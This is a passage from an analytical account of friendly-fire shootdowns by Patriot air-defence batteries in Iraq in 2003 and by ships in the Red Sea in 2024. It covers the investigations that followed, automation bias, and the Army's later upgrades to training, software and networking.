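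It would have been safer to switch the batteries to semi-automatic mode against ballistic missiles before bringing the launchers up, because firing would still have needed one approval. That takes time, and whoever gives the order has to know which mode the batteries are in. The director was in the battalion's station, while the relevant settings were at the batteries. Hawley thinks that the director, on whose memory the safeguard largely depended, either did not know the mode or forgot it in the rush.

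Agreement between the stations made the operators more confident than they should have been. They treated the reports as independent, but the stations used the same kind of radar and software, and the operators exchanged conclusions as they went. For illustration, suppose each of three stations wrongly reports a missile once in every 100 checks. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million checks, so their agreement is very strong evidence. If a single cause, such as radar interference, produces the errors at all three stations at once, they will be wrong together once in 100 checks, and three reports are no better evidence than one.

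An operator could quickly check a track by pressing a tab to display more data, including whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs reports that the interceptors launched before anyone at Echo did this.

The crew of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, first saw the other F/A-18 on their screens as an unknown, and its symbol then changed to that of a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They were farther from the front and had more time. Riggs does not say whether Alpha's launchers were still on standby, but if they were, the officers' check was the second look that commanders had wanted.

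The next day Echo's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the battalion and had the authority to fire, but their officers no longer trusted the system and held back. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. CNAS argues that human involvement kept the 2003 accidents from growing into mass fratricide. This episode supports that argument, though the crew became this cautious only after a fatal accident.

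### What did the interceptors aim at?

There are two accounts of what the Patriot crews saw on their screens. In Central Command's account, the operators mistook White's jet itself for a missile. Hawley similarly wrote in 2007 that the jet was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile.

By 2017 Hawley was giving a different account, in which electromagnetic interference had caused the system to track a missile that did not exist. A PAC-3 destroys its target by hitting it. The ground radar directs it toward the predicted meeting point, and it turns on its own seeker for the final approach. In Hawley's account, these interceptors found no ballistic missile there but detected White's jet nearby. Scharre gives the same explanation, but CNAS cites correspondence with Hawley for the part about the seeker, so the two accounts are not independent on that point.

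Several details support the false-track explanation. Scharre reports that White's transponder was working and that Patriot displayed his jet as an aircraft. Riggs's sources describe two symbols at the battalion's station, a ballistic missile and a separate unknown. If there were two tracks, a friendly reply could not have saved White, because it would have protected his jet's track while the interceptors flew at the missile track. However, Alpha's crew saw the second jet's own symbol turn into a missile, which fits the first account better.

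Ding describes a mechanism that could reconcile them. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false ballistic missile trajectories. If this happened, a real aircraft helped produce the track of a missile that did not exist. This might explain why White was close enough for a seeker to find him.

Nobody is likely to settle the matter because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working. His sources were anonymous and not always right. They said the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile, which both official investigations contradict. The false track seems the more likely explanation, because it accounts for the separate aircraft symbol and matches what the battalion had been seeing for weeks.

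Whether the system misclassified a real aircraft or generated a false track doesn't affect the question of who fired, because either error would have led a battery in automatic mode to treat the target as a ballistic missile. The distinction does matter for prevention. Tighter criteria or a better IFF check might protect a misclassified aircraft, but an IFF check can't help with a false track because there is no transponder to query.

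### Restrictions after the second shootdown

Patriot units belonged to the Army but operated under Air Force control. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. Hawley notes that getting approval was often impractical against ballistic missiles, and that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. In the earlier example of a Scud-like missile, the crew had about 17 seconds to decide, and a request to another headquarters could easily have taken that long.

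Patriot crews fired no more missiles in the campaign. They faced no more ballistic missiles either, so the restriction protected aircraft but was never tested against a missile attack. Riggs reported that Echo still had authority to fire the following day, which suggests that the order took some time to arrive or to apply everywhere. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley described them in 2017.

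Trench Art reports that commanders also barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. Unencrypted IFF could help only where a battery had the right codes, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded them.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft answer a test query after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Either measure might have saved ZG710 by alerting its crew to use the procedure for returning without IFF. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would fit its whole Tornado GR4 fleet with a newer IFF system by mid-2007.

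### Blame

Nobody was punished for shooting down the Tornado. Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The lieutenant had stayed at her post during the investigation, and her battery destroyed another Iraqi ballistic missile the night after the shootdown.

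The American and British findings are compatible but differ in emphasis. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The RAF board treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, and five of the others concerned the battery's classification criteria, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the jet while following its self-defence rules. The board judged those rules not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. That finding clears the crew, but it also means that another crew following the same rules could have shot down the jet.

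The F/A-18 case was more contentious. An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors after launch. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but its summary did not describe the violations. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so apparently nobody acted on the board's recommendation. White's father, who had flown transport aircraft in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

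Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. The board had decided that there was enough evidence at the time to stop the engagement. He called this hindsight bias, because the evidence looked clear only to people who already knew the outcome. He thought the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do. He also doubted that the people who launched the interceptors knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

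His objection is persuasive but incomplete. The officers at Alpha showed that a crew could question a convincing missile track, and the data they used was also available at Echo. But the Alpha officers checked the track before a launch and had more time. The tactical director would have had only seconds to notice that the order to get ready had caused two missiles to fire, realise that the target was false and abort them, while three stations all showed a ballistic missile about to land on American troops.

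## What the Patriot investigations found and what the Army changed

The boards that investigated the 2003 shootdowns focused mainly on what had gone wrong on two nights, while other investigators examined how the Army had come to use Patriot in a way that made such mistakes likely. The Pentagon commissioned one study from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, and the commanding general at Fort Bliss requested another from the Army Research Laboratory. Both concluded that operators needed more control over the system. The Army accepted much of this advice, but similar errors continued to occur in its tests.

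### Three shortfalls in a successful defence

A Defense Science Board task force studied the question from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but in the public summary, the Defense Science Board (2005) called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine missile interceptions, the ninth probably succeeded, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

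In this campaign, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Both shootdowns therefore depended on the system showing a missile where there was a jet.

The task force identified three shortfalls, starting with IFF. Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. With 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot batteries, the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown. The task force wanted a repaired Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft. This finding fits the Tornado, whose transponder had failed, better than the F/A-18, whose transponder was apparently working.

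Patriot also shared too little information with other systems, such as Aegis ships and the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft. The links and software for exchanging data and matching up tracks were "simply not there", though people tended to assume that the systems did this routinely, and a battery could be "very much alone".

The last shortfall was that Patriot operated largely automatically and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force thought this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war, the coalition flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile that Patriot engaged. The remedy was to involve operators more, which would require new software, displays and training.

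A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. He also stressed that two of the shortfalls went beyond Patriot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Both statements are defensible, but the task force complained that the design suited a different war. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without slowing the decision much. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, worried that the Pentagon might overreact and slow future operations.

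The task force expected future wars to be harder, with Patriot fighting aircraft and missiles at once, and it recommended more human oversight for them. That oversight would be difficult because operators have the least time for it during a heavy attack.

### From design to over-trust

In an email that Hawley quotes, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to get operators to be vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. In the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley and his colleagues read the boards' documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. Vane wanted them to explain how air defenders had reached a point where such shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than reconstruct the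 incidents again.

The project found a chain of causes that began decades earlier, which Hawley set out in 2007. The chain starts with "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automated what they could while hardly anyone worked out which tasks were left for operators or how to train people for them.

Known software faults, confidence left over from 1991, and the crews' limited training and experience made this more dangerous. Crews who had mastered their drills believed they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The result was automation bias, in which operators stopped checking the system closely and did what it recommended.

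Each upgrade added some automation, so operators gradually became supervisors of a machine without anyone deciding at any one point that they should. The Army kept training and testing crews much as before.

Hawley's team recommended that the Army rethink the operators' role and develop more expert crews. The team said soldiers, not the software, should make the final decision to fire, and that approving every recommendation without question would not count as making that decision. The Defense Science Board's full report gave similar advice in the passages that Hawley was allowed to quote. It recommended that Patriot move toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

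This explanation shows well why a wrong label could go unchallenged, but it fits the Tornado case less well, because that crew did look for confirmation by asking other units over the radio. Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds to decide, while the British Ministry of Defence says they had a minute. If he is right, even a sceptical, well-trained crew would have had little chance to find the error. Vane had also suggested the diagnosis when he made his request, by complaining of an "absolute trust in automation". But the Army board and the Defense Science Board both found much the same problem, so it is unlikely that Hawley's team simply told the general what he expected to hear.

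### Failures above the battery

McCarthy, whose MIT thesis covers only the Tornado, looked for causes higher up the chain of command. The thesis uses a method developed by McCarthy's supervisor, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure of control. Each level of an organisation should set limits on the level below and receive information back from it. Everyone acts on a mental model of the situation, and accidents tend to happen when the model is wrong. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, the Tornado crew believed their IFF worked, and both behaved sensibly given those beliefs.

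McCarthy's analysis found something missing at every level.

| Level | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Patriot battery | It relied on Mode 4 alone to recognise friendly aircraft, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad |
| Patriot battalion | It let the battery operate without a second source of identification, and did not send narrower criteria by radio |
| RAF air wing | Ground staff checked only Mode 4 before take-off, and nobody caught the missing replies in flight |
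| Land and air commands | They shared too little of the air picture, and the approach procedures for the air base ignored where the Patriots were |
| Combined headquarters | Its policies on IFF checks and on aircraft flying near batteries were incomplete |

The row on the air wing adds the most to this account. An RAF missile unit regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, but it did not report a fault on this one. There is also no sign that any controller noticed during the rest of the mission that the jet was not answering IFF queries. McCarthy recommends querying each aircraft whenever one controller hands it over to another, and telling its crew if it fails to answer. The thesis also describes a weakness in checks on the ground. If the same people load and test the codes, they will probably test against the codes they loaded, so a wrong set would pass.

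McCarthy worked from the published British and American reports, so the thesis rearranges known facts and adds little new evidence. In some of the findings, McCarthy infers that a policy was bad because the result was bad. For instance, the battalion might have had a reason, not mentioned in the reports, for not sending narrower criteria.

None of the three studies puts the main blame on the operators, but their remedies differ. Hawley's focus on the people at the console and the software they supervise, while many of McCarthy's would take effect before a missile symbol appeared on the screen. The Defense Science Board wanted some of each. Remedies that act before the symbol appears look stronger for the Tornado, because a person probably approved that shot and would have needed better information to refuse it. Requiring approval could have been enough to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown, since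 by Hawley's account the officer who gave the order did not mean to fire.

### Two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties

Hawley calls the rate of two wrong engagements in 11, or 18 per cent, unacceptable. The percentage is high largely because Iraq fired so few missiles for Patriot to engage. Across some 41,000 sorties, the same two errors amount to one per 20,500, which sounds much safer.

Suppose that friendly aircraft fly *F* sorties, that each sortie has a chance *q* of drawing a wrongful shot, and that the batteries engage *N* real missiles. The expected number of wrongful shots is *Fq*, and their share of all engagements is about

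*Fq* / (*Fq* + *N*).

With *F* at 41,000 and *q* at one in 20,500, only the number of missiles changes in this table.

| Missiles engaged | Wrongful shots | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

The system is no better at distinguishing jets from missiles in the bottom row than in the top row, and it shoots down two jets in both. The rows differ in how much the defence achieves alongside those two losses.

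Whether automatic mode is justified depends on how many more missiles it stops than semi-automatic mode would. Suppose, to give semi-automatic mode the benefit of the doubt, that requiring approval would prevent both mistaken shootdowns. Suppose also that waiting for approval lets through one missile in 100 when they arrive singly and one in five when they arrive in large salvos. Against nine single missiles, automatic mode would prevent an average of 0.09 missile hits but shoot down two jets. To prefer it, a commander would have to consider a missile hit about 22 times as bad as the loss of a jet. Against 900 missiles in large salvos, automatic mode would prevent 180 hits and still shoot down two jets, and almost any commander would choose it.

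The risk also depends on how long the mode is on. The coalition flew about 57 sorties an hour. If its batteries had used automatic mode for only one hour around each of the nine missile attacks, about 510 sorties would have flown during those hours. At one wrongful shot per 20,500 sorties, the expected number of mistakes would have been 0.025 instead of two. This assumes mistakes are equally likely at any hour, which is optimistic because crews are more willing to believe a missile symbol when they expect an attack. Limiting the mode to those hours would also require enough warning to switch it on before the first missile arrives.

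Automatic mode is therefore easiest to justify while a dense missile attack lasts and few friendly aircraft are nearby. It is hardest to justify as the standing setting in a campaign where many aircraft are flying and missiles are only occasional, as in 2003. Despite his criticism, Hawley thought in 2017 that large ballistic missile attacks called for a high level of automation.

These calculations rest on several simplifications. A heavy attack could raise the rate of wrongful shots, because it brings more tracks, falling debris and hurried crews. If the rate rose tenfold, ten times as many jets would be wrongly engaged, though they would still account for only 20 of 920 engagements, or 2.2 per cent. Sorties are also a crude measure of exposure, since some aircraft never flew near a battery and others passed several. Finally, two events give only a rough estimate of the rate. If wrongful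 shots occur independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one per 170,000 sorties to one per 5,700.

The figure of one per 20,500 also includes shootdowns in both firing modes. Only the F/A-18 shootdown was clearly automatic, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably approved the shot. Requiring approval everywhere might therefore have saved one jet rather than two, which would halve the losses attributed to automatic mode in the example above.

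### The test of 2006–2007

By 2005 the Army was already changing Patriot's hardware, software and tactics, according to a statement quoted in MIT Technology Review. Its most ambitious idea was to move the decision to fire from the battery's control station to a new fire coordination centre at the battalion's command post. Air defenders had come to accept that "two people inside a van", in words Hawley quotes, were no longer enough to run engagements. The new centre would resemble the operations room of an Aegis cruiser, although the crew of USS Vincennes had worked in such a room when they mistakenly shot down an airliner. The Army needed to find out whether the centre would give people a better picture of the airspace, and whether they could use it quickly enough.

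The Army tested the centre together with a large software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, which was meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq. The test ran from the summer of 2006 to early 2007, and Hawley's team monitored the soldiers' performance. Hawley reports, without giving counts, that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections.

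The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, covered the same test in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*. Patriot exchanged information with other air defence systems much better than in 2002, though some problems remained. But the new software gave some operators more work, and some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

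It is hard to tell from this test whether the new software and the centre were effective. Hawley himself points out that a mistake could have come from the design or from the crew's inexperience, because the soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance. The Army also had only one simulator of the kind it needed, so it could test only one battery at a time. It therefore could not reproduce the conditions of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which several batteries and a battalion station reinforced one another's mistake.

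Later events help to explain why the training problem lasted. Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support the software's conditional release, on the promise that fixes would follow. When a test finds a fault in equipment, the programme manager has to submit a plan for correcting it, and an independent evaluator follows the progress. Nothing similar existed for faults in training. The evaluator could report a training problem to the responsible commands but could not make them respond.

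### Upgrades from 2008 to 2018

The next version, Build 6.5, misclassified some targets in ground tests in late 2008. It also fired on some that it should have left alone and failed to fire on others that it should have engaged. *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, DOT&E's entry for 2009, describes these as "some incidents" in a test that met most of its objectives. In a trial in May 2009, the Army reviewed 102 critical tasks for Patriot soldiers. It confirmed 19 unchanged, made small changes to 19, rewrote 46 and could not test the other 18. Rewriting nearly half of the tasks suggests that the instructions had fallen well behind the equipment.

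Build 6.5's operational test, which ended in July 2010, was the first to use two linked simulators, so the battalion had to deal with a combined picture from two batteries. DOT&E concluded that Patriot's complexity had "exceeded the current operator capabilities and training". This was broader than the 2007 finding, which concerned only some operations. In 2016 DOT&E warned that problems from the Build 7 test could carry over into Build 8 if the Army didn't correct them.

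Build 8 addressed the causes of the 2003 shootdowns more directly. Its aims included improving identification and the Mode 5 interrogator and reducing false tracks. After an operational test that ended in November 2017, DOT&E judged its combat effectiveness similar to or better than Build 7's. But the office found "long-standing shortfalls in reliability and training" and new problems in how soldiers and the system worked together. Its public report does not describe these problems or give an error rate for friendly aircraft.

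Hawley's account from January 2017 is also mixed. He thought the Army's most important change was to accept that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight to the firing process, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the system's labels. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, incidents like those in Iraq still occurred, especially when events did not go as scripted.

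Hawley attributes part of this to how the Pentagon develops weapons. It fixes the requirements early and leaves most of the serious testing until the design is nearly complete, when large changes are expensive. Upgrades can therefore make the software more accurate without giving operators a job they can do well.

### Mode 5 and IBCS

The task force had asked for repairs to Mode 4, and the armed forces eventually began to replace it with Mode 5. The Army developed its own Mode 5 interrogator for air defence units, while the Air Force and Navy ran separate programmes. DOT&E had begun to oversee the work in 2006 because equipment from so many programmes and suppliers might not work together. The services tested Mode 5 jointly off the US East Coast in June 2013. DOT&E reported that realistic testing had helped to resolve its earlier concern that nobody had tried Mode 5 across many connected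 systems.

Mode 5 should reduce the number of friendly aircraft that fail to answer, but like Mode 4, it does not help identify airliners or false tracks.

The Army's main answer to the isolation of its batteries is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). It connects Patriot radars and launchers, along with Sentinel air-surveillance radars, to a common network, so a launcher no longer has to depend on its own battery's radar. Soldiers in engagement operations centres watch the combined picture and direct the weapons, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*.

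A network like this could have helped in both 2003 cases. Another radar might have followed the Tornado long enough to show that it was an aircraft coming home. Interference between Patriot radars might not have produced the same false missile on a different type of radar. But a network can also spread a wrong label to more launchers, and it helps only the units connected to it. The battery that shot down the Tornado was not connected to a network.

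IBCS finished its first full operational test in October 2022. In April 2023, the programme received approval for full-rate production and for a conditional release to one test battalion in the United States. In its report for 2024, DOT&E still asked the Army to finish correcting problems from the 2022 test and to demonstrate the corrections. The Army's own account, *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025), reports that a further operational test ended on 2 October 2025, when soldiers used IBCS in a flight test against two manoeuvring cruise missiles. Such a flight test can show that the network guides a shot to its target, but it is little evidence of how well crews would recognise a friendly jet in crowded airspace.

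The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, said that month that early production equipment was on its way to Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to EDR Magazine's *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test* (2025). Many Patriot units may have to wait for theirs. Laird (2026), in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, puts planned production at about two battalion sets a year and argues for four times as many. He presents IBCS as the solution to friendly fire between units with separate air pictures, but the public test results are too limited to justify that much confidence. DOT&E expected the first chance to test several new radars and launchers together on the network to come in 2026.

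### Training and authority to fire in 2026

The public evidence on how well Patriot crews are trained is several years old. DOT&E's finding of long-standing shortfalls dates from 2018, and a March 2023 report with its assessment of whether soldiers can operate IBCS and have enough training for it is classified. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers IBCS but has no separate entry for Patriot among its Army programmes. In it, DOT&E promises more attention to operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and says that surveys are "often the only means" of evaluating them. Hawley warned in 2007 that people who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know", and so advised against relying on questionnaires alone to judge how operators affect a system's performance.

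It is also unclear who now has the authority to fire. Hawley wrote in January 2017 that the Air Force still held it for every Patriot shot, as it had since the F/A-18 shootdown. Official descriptions of IBCS explain where soldiers sit and what they can control, but not whose permission they need. Commanders may delegate that authority differently from one theatre to another, or during an attack. Without the current orders, nobody outside the military can tell whether a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile must wait for an Air Force controller, or may approve the shot itself or leave it to the automatic mode.

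## Ships under attack in the Red Sea, 2023–2025

While the Army tried out Patriot's upgrades in simulators and on test ranges, Navy crews spent more than a year using Aegis under real attack, their longest test in combat. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel. By the end of January 2024, American destroyers had fought more than 40 engagements off Yemen, according to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024). By December 2024, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a Navy chart cited by Air Force Times.

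The crews faced threats of very different speeds. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a Houthi cruise missile's speed as about 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres per second. That is close to the speed of the slower missile in the earlier example, which reached the ship about 82 seconds after crossing the horizon. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres per second would take more than eight minutes to cover the same distance. A crew had time to approve each shot at a drone but might not have had time to do so for a missile, and it first had to identify which of the two was approaching. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi fire sometimes left sailors "just seconds" to decide.

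### A missile one mile from USS Gravely

On 30 January 2024 a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. US Central Command announced the interception that day. A senior defence official later confirmed the distance and the use of Phalanx, according to Military Times (2024). Four officials gave the same account in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. They said no American ship had needed the gun before then in the Red Sea interceptions, because destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more.

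Even an interception eight miles from the ship leaves the crew little time to decide. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the missile takes about 33 seconds to fly from the horizon to the eight-mile mark. Building a track takes 10 seconds and the interceptor needs about 16 to reach that point, so the crew has six or seven seconds to decide. An aircraft or another ship could give the crew more time by detecting the missile earlier.

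At one nautical mile, the missile was about six seconds from Gravely, so the Phalanx gun may well have been in automatic mode. But someone who had followed the missile from farther out could also have approved the shot in manual mode. CNN's description of Phalanx as an "automated machine gun" doesn't show which mode the crew had chosen that night. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that another official declined to discuss how the ship shot the missile down.

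The official who spoke to Military Times would not say why the crew had used the gun when the ship carries longer-range missiles. The missiles may have missed, or the crew may have detected the threat late. Earlier that month, on 9 January, the British destroyer HMS Diamond also used guns against a drone at close range, and it shot down seven drones that day, according to The Maritime Executive.

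### The frigate Hessen fires at an American drone

In late February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two SM-2 missiles, which Aegis ships also use, at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone. Both missiles missed. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, confirmed that the ship had fired at a drone that turned out not to be hostile, according to Overt Defense's *German Frigate Hessen Shoots Down Two Houthi Drones In Red Sea* (2024). A US defence official confirmed to Navy Times (2024) that the target was an American MQ-9 and dated the incident to 27 February. TurDef, describing a briefing to the German parliament, gives 24 February.

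The German frigate Hessen had been in the region only a few days. It belonged to a European Union mission, outside the command and communications structure of the American-led force, as The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* explains. The American Reaper drone was flying with its transponder off. The crew tried to find out from allies whose it was, but a German defence spokesman said the attempt "didn't work". The crew then fired at it under their self-defence rules.

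This was almost certainly not an automatic engagement, because the crew asked about the contact before deciding to fire. The crew had more than a few seconds to decide, since a Reaper is slow, but more time would have helped only if someone had been able to answer their question. The drone's silence was especially hard to interpret because Houthi drones were flying in the same area, and Hessen shot down two on 27 February.

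The frigate fired at the Reaper twice and missed both times, which Business Insider attributes to a malfunction of the ship's radar.

### A cruiser new to its strike group

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s on 22 December 2024 and shot one down, although the ship nominally had the links to friendly forces that Hessen lacked. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh led an investigation, and the Navy released his heavily redacted 152-page report on 4 December 2025.

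Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and coordinated air defence for the carrier's strike group. It had just finished a long refit and, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), was the first ship to deploy from a programme to keep the Navy's ageing cruisers in service. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the group had planned a ten-day exercise before leaving, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut it to two days. A strike group official told investigators that the group had simply moved down a list, with no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

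The deployment did not make up for this. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It reached the Red Sea on 18 December, and three days later Truman launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The cruiser's crew had taken no part in planning the strikes. Not every unit had received the air wing's air defence plan, and the watch team on Gettysburg did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

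The ship's equipment had also been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on two of the systems. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, was "noticeably degraded" and kept dropping out. The IFF system sometimes showed old replies, failed to show encrypted Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies to the tracks on CEC, a network that combines radar data from across the group. Crew members knew about many of these failures, but reports of them did not properly reach their superiors.

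### The night of 21 December

The strike aircraft took off at about 5 pm Greenwich time. Link 16 went down about an hour later and did not return until just after 9 pm. The Houthis struck back with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew of Gettysburg expected, so commanders reassigned more of the jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change "surprised" him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. The group then spent several hours fighting off the attack, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*.

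Late that evening the jets headed back to the carrier. On Gettysburg, a new watch was taking over the operations room. The incoming team did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). A helicopter was also landing on the ship. Cruisers shut down part of their main radar during a landing to avoid harming the helicopter, and Gettysburg's crew restored full coverage only shortly before the shots. The group's airborne radar aircraft, an E-2D Hawkeye, might have filled the gap, but its radar also had a fault.

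Some radio calls about the returning jets went unanswered, and people on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. When more jets appeared on the screens, they were labelled "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Business Insider adds that there was some confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended, and that fatigue may have contributed.

The new watch was therefore wrong about both the IFF system and the number of friendly aircraft in the air, and each error made the other worse. Suppose ten friendly jets are still flying and one missile is approaching. If IFF misses one reply in 100, a contact that does not answer is a missile about nine times in ten. If a fault hides half of the replies, five jets and the missile will be silent, so a silent contact is a friendly jet five times in six. A team that trusts the equipment and thinks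 all the jets have landed will conclude that the contact is almost certainly a missile.

### Two missiles in about a minute

The first target was an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets and was approaching the carrier. Its pilot and weapons officer saw an SM-2 rise from Gettysburg and assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone until it turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers pulled both from the water. According to Air Force Times, Gettysburg fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 pm Greenwich time, or about 2:25 am on 22 December in Yemen.

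A second F/A-18F, which had recently refuelled from the first, was about a minute behind, and its crew saw the first jet explode. When another missile rose and curved toward them, the pilot switched on the afterburners and the two men prepared to eject, but the pilot asked for one more second. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet, shaking it, before falling into the sea. The Aviationist gives the distance as 100 feet. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Central Command's first statement mentioned only the jet that was lost.

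People on the carrier noticed the mistake almost at once. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks on the display where the system had shown an enemy missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a codeword for this situation, "Bittersweet". But for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who was keeping watch for the admiral in command, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

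Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That would have been difficult, since the admiral would have had at most a minute to understand what the first missile had hit and get an order through. The five minutes of silence are harder to excuse, and they left the third jet dependent on Gettysburg's own crew.

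### Who ordered the shots, and in what mode?

People ordered the shots. The investigators wrote that the captain's "decision to engage was neither reasonable nor prudent", and in a passage quoted by Business Insider they refer to "the decisions to shoot", in the plural. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, also spoke of an "order to fire" when he discussed the report with Task & Purpose. As on USS Vincennes, a captain approved a shot at an aircraft that his team had misidentified.

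The War Zone, Air Force Times and Task & Purpose do not say which mode Aegis was in, quote the orders or say who carried them out. A captain's decision to shoot fits semi-automatic mode, or Auto with the final approval left to a person. It fits Auto-Special, the fully automatic setting, much less well. The third aircraft is further evidence against Auto-Special, because a system firing by itself on tracks of this kind would probably have fired at that jet too unless somebody intervened. This evidence is not conclusive, and it does not show how much of the work before the order, including the choice of targets, was automatic.

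Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) describes this report as the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released together on the deployment's accidents. The Navy removed the names of those responsible, any punishments, and many of the conclusions. The released version does not name Hodges. A senior officer told journalists that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" and that he felt no obligation "to publish those results to the world".

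### The evidence that the jets were friendly

The investigators wrote that watch teams across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes that information in more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it months before the Navy released its report, relied on informants he does not name, and suspected that the Navy would make Hodges a scapegoat. The investigation later supported his account of the IFF faults, the data-link problems and the reduced radar coverage, which makes the rest of what he wrote more credible but does not confirm it.

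| Evidence | Why it did not stop the shots |
|---|---|
| Replies to encrypted IFF queries | The ship's IFF system was failing, and the new watch did not know |
| Positions sent over Link 16 | The link was unreliable, and the ship had a fault affecting the messages that identify friendly units |
| An earlier friendly IFF reply (Eyer) | The ship lost the jet when it reduced radar coverage, and the crew identified it afresh as a missile when it reappeared |
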